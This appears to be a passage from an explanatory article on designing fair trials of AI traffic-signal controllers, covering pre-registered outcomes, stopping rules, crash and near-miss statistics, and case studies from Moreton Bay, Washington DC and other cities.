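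Before the trial starts, the city should publish the main outcome it will measure, the days it will exclude and the result it would count as success. Ten outcomes measured in four periods of the day give 40 comparisons. Even if the AI made no difference, two of them on average would look significant at the 5% level, and a vendor could report only those two.

The plan should also include stopping rules. The city might switch the AI off for the day if a queue blocks the junction behind it for five minutes or a pedestrian waits longer than a set maximum, and end the trial if the AI delays an ambulance twice.

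Days when staff switch the AI off must still count as AI days. Suppose the average queue is 33 cars without the AI. With it, the average is 30 on 14 days and 90 on one day when staff switch it off. The average over all 15 days is 34, slightly worse than without the AI. If the analyst drops the bad day because staff intervened, the trial shows a 9% improvement.

### A year of routine use, then staged expansion

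A successful trial justifies routine use in one district, within tested limits. A year of use there covers snow, school holidays, street festivals, several software updates and some staff changes. The city should watch how the system performs after the vendor's engineers leave, because it needs evidence that its own staff can run the system without them. Staff should record every switch to the fallback and every detector that stays broken for more than a week.

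When the city extends the AI to more districts, it can draw lots to decide which go next. Districts still waiting can then be compared with those that already have the AI, at little extra cost. Letting one system coordinate signals, buses and taxis would need its own trial, because good results for signals alone don't show how the AI would affect bus cancellations. A fair trial would compare the single system with the same services under separate control.

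### Why a pilot cannot prove that crashes will fall

Crashes are too rare for a pilot to measure. If the AI is on for half the time, the number of crashes needed to detect a change is roughly:

N = (1.4 / (0.5 − p))²

N is the total number of crashes in both conditions, and p is the share of them expected while the AI is on. The 1.4 reflects the same 80% chance of detection and 5% risk of a false alarm. If the AI prevents 10% of crashes, p is 0.9 / 1.9, or about 0.474, and N is about 2,800.

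The candidate junctions in Manchester, New Hampshire, averaged six crashes a year by VHB's count. If a junction has six crashes a year without the AI and 5.4 with it, a trial would need about 490 junction-years to record 2,800 crashes, or 22 years at Manchester's 22 equipped junctions. The candidates may also have been more dangerous than average. If a typical junction has two crashes a year, the trial would need nearly 1,500 junction-years.

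A city with 1,600 junctions could collect that much data in under a year, but only by putting the AI in charge of about half of them. The city would then have expanded the AI's authority before it had the evidence meant to justify the expansion.

Larger effects are easier to detect. Queensland tested a radar system that keeps the opposing lights red when a driver seems about to run a red light. Crashes related to red-light violations fell by 33% at the junctions that had it, according to Aspley News' *Success of ‘Hold the Red’ Trial Prompts Expansion to Enhance Road Safety*. By the formula above, detecting an effect that large takes about 190 such crashes. But that device targets one type of crash, and a controller that mainly changes waiting times would probably have a smaller and less predictable effect.

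A simulation cannot show whether a controller is safe if it leaves out the behaviour that causes crashes. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) uses real traffic counts from a junction in Kuwait, but assumes that every driver obeys the signals. If a controller made real drivers more likely to run red lights, this simulation would not show it.

### What near misses can tell a city

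Near misses are much more common than crashes, so researchers often count them instead. One measure is time to collision, the seconds left before two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. If a car travelling at 15 metres a second is 10 metres behind one travelling at 10 metres a second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. Another measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, such as the 1.2 seconds between a pedestrian stepping clear of a lane and a car crossing the same spot.

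If cameras record ten near misses a day at a junction, they will record 2,800 in 280 days. MAIC, Queensland's motor accident insurance regulator, funded this kind of video analysis at four major junctions in Logan City. The analysis identified sites with a higher risk of rear-end crashes, the most common type of crash in the state's injury insurance claims.

A fall in near misses does not guarantee an equal fall in crashes. An AI that keeps traffic moving may prevent many mild rear-end near misses while causing a few more high-speed conflicts with pedestrians, and the total would still fall. The city should count each type separately and give more weight to high-speed conflicts. The cut-off for counting a near miss also matters, since a limit of 1.5 seconds may give a different result from a limit of 3. The NSW Government reported that fewer people in Manly stepped out on the flashing red.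 This is encouraging, but it is also an indirect measure of safety, and nobody yet knows how many injuries it prevents.

Near misses are most useful as a warning. If dangerous near misses increase in the first month, a city can stop the trial without waiting for someone to get hurt.

### Moreton Bay: several changes at one junction

The trial planned in Petrie, Queensland, would provide crash data from one junction in its first 12 months. As far as published reports show, it had not begun by early October 2026. iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI for traffic* reports that after the first year the council will move to more complex sites and write a business case before any citywide rollout, and that it expects the pilot to end in early 2029.

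That order is sensible, and 12 months is long enough for a good on/off trial of waiting times. But the council plans to make several changes together: replacing the signal controller, adding four cameras and two laser scanners, abandoning fixed groups of movements, and shortening the all-red interval.

A shorter all-red interval saves time without any AI. In the quieter Webster example, cutting one second from each of the two phase changes lowers the lost time from 8 to 6 seconds and the recommended cycle from about 57 seconds to 47. If the council compared the old junction with the new one, it would credit that saving to the AI. To avoid this, it could install the new equipment and intervals first, run conventional timings on them for a few weeks, and only then switch the AI on and off at random.

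The all-red interval also affects safety. Queensland's radar system lengthens it when a driver may run the light, while Moreton Bay plans to shorten it for everyone. The city says it will keep safe margins, and it may be right, but a year of crash data from one junction cannot confirm that. Counting near misses between vehicles that enter late and vehicles that start early would be a better check.

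The junction leads to a university car park, according to Information Age's *AI powered traffic lights to free up congested roads*. Traffic there probably follows the teaching calendar, so comparing a month of lectures with a month of holidays would not show whether the AI had helped. Even a well-run trial would be weak evidence for how the AI would perform on a commuter avenue with ten signals in a row. iTnews could not establish whether the trial will use the existing loops in the road as a comparison or only as extra input for the AI. Using them to count cars independently of the AI would cost almost nothing.

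### Washington, DC: measurement before control

Washington has expanded its system much faster but given it far less authority. The city's transport department monitored more than 50 junctions for a year with a platform called Luminus, then extended it to more than 1,600, according to APTA Passenger Transport's *DDOT Uses Data Analytics to Advance Smart Signal Operations Across Washington, DC* (2026). The platform uses data from vehicle trips to show where signal timings may need attention, and engineers decide what to change.

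Expanding from 50 junctions to 1,600 would be reckless for an untested controller, but it is reasonable for a monitoring system, because a wrong reading wastes an engineer's time rather than blocking a street. The announcement calls the pilot successful but gives no figures, so it does not show whether the platform shortened waits.

If the platform flags 100 junctions and engineers have time to retime only 50 this year, the department could choose the 50 by lot and compare them fairly with the other 50. This would show whether retiming helped, even though the worst junctions tend to improve on their own.

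Vehicle data are sparse on quiet streets. If 40 vehicles an hour use a side street and 5% of them send data, the platform receives data on about two trips an hour. The data also leave out people on foot, so the city would need another source for pedestrians' waiting times. Even so, a year of records from 1,600 junctions would be an excellent baseline if Washington later tested an AI controller, and it would show how much updated signal timings achieve without one.

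### Can small cities afford this?

Moreton Bay's test at one junction costs 170,000 Australian dollars, according to Man of Many, which expects a 15-million-dollar corridor rollout to follow. At the same price per junction, a 20-junction trial would cost 3.4 million. A town with a dozen signals and one traffic engineer could not pay for that, and might reasonably ask why it should run its own trial when larger cities could do the testing.

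Testing also delays benefits. If a controller saves 20,000 drivers 10 seconds each per day, an on/off trial that leaves it off half the time forgoes about 28 hours of savings a day, or roughly 5,000 hours over half a year.

Much of the cost, however, is for equipment the city would buy anyway. Once the controller is in place, switching it off on random days costs little, and if the city can't switch it off, that is a more serious problem than the cost of the test. If the test shows that the controller doesn't help, the city also avoids paying for it at every other junction, which in Moreton Bay's case could save far more than the test costs.

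Cities can share the trial stages that don't depend on local streets. A state laboratory can test each combination of AI software and signal controller once, then publish the results. The State of Oregon's *HILS Instruction Manual* describes a virtual connection between simulators and real controllers that avoids the cost of a physical interface. Fifty towns with ten equipped junctions each could pool their crash records and collect 500 junction-years of data in one year, if they all recorded crashes the same way. Waiting times are harder to share, because a result from a university car park may not apply to a market square.

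A city that buys from several vendors still needs a proper comparison. Daily Hive's *Changes may be coming to some traffic lights in a city* reports that a council outside Edmonton, Canada, is considering one company's AI on two corridors and has asked staff about piloting competitors elsewhere. If each company gets a different road, the council will not know whether a better result came from the software or the road. Switching each system on and off on randomly chosen days would at least show what it adds on its own corridor.

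A small city can also give the AI less authority and do less testing. If it retimes its signals with outside advice, it needs a check by an engineer and a before-and-after count rather than a year of trials. If it later wants software that changes the lights on its own, it can choose a controller that a similar town has already tested, then run a short on/off trial to check for local problems. If traffic varies as in the earlier example, six or seven weeks would be enough to detect a 10% change in delay, but not a 5% change.
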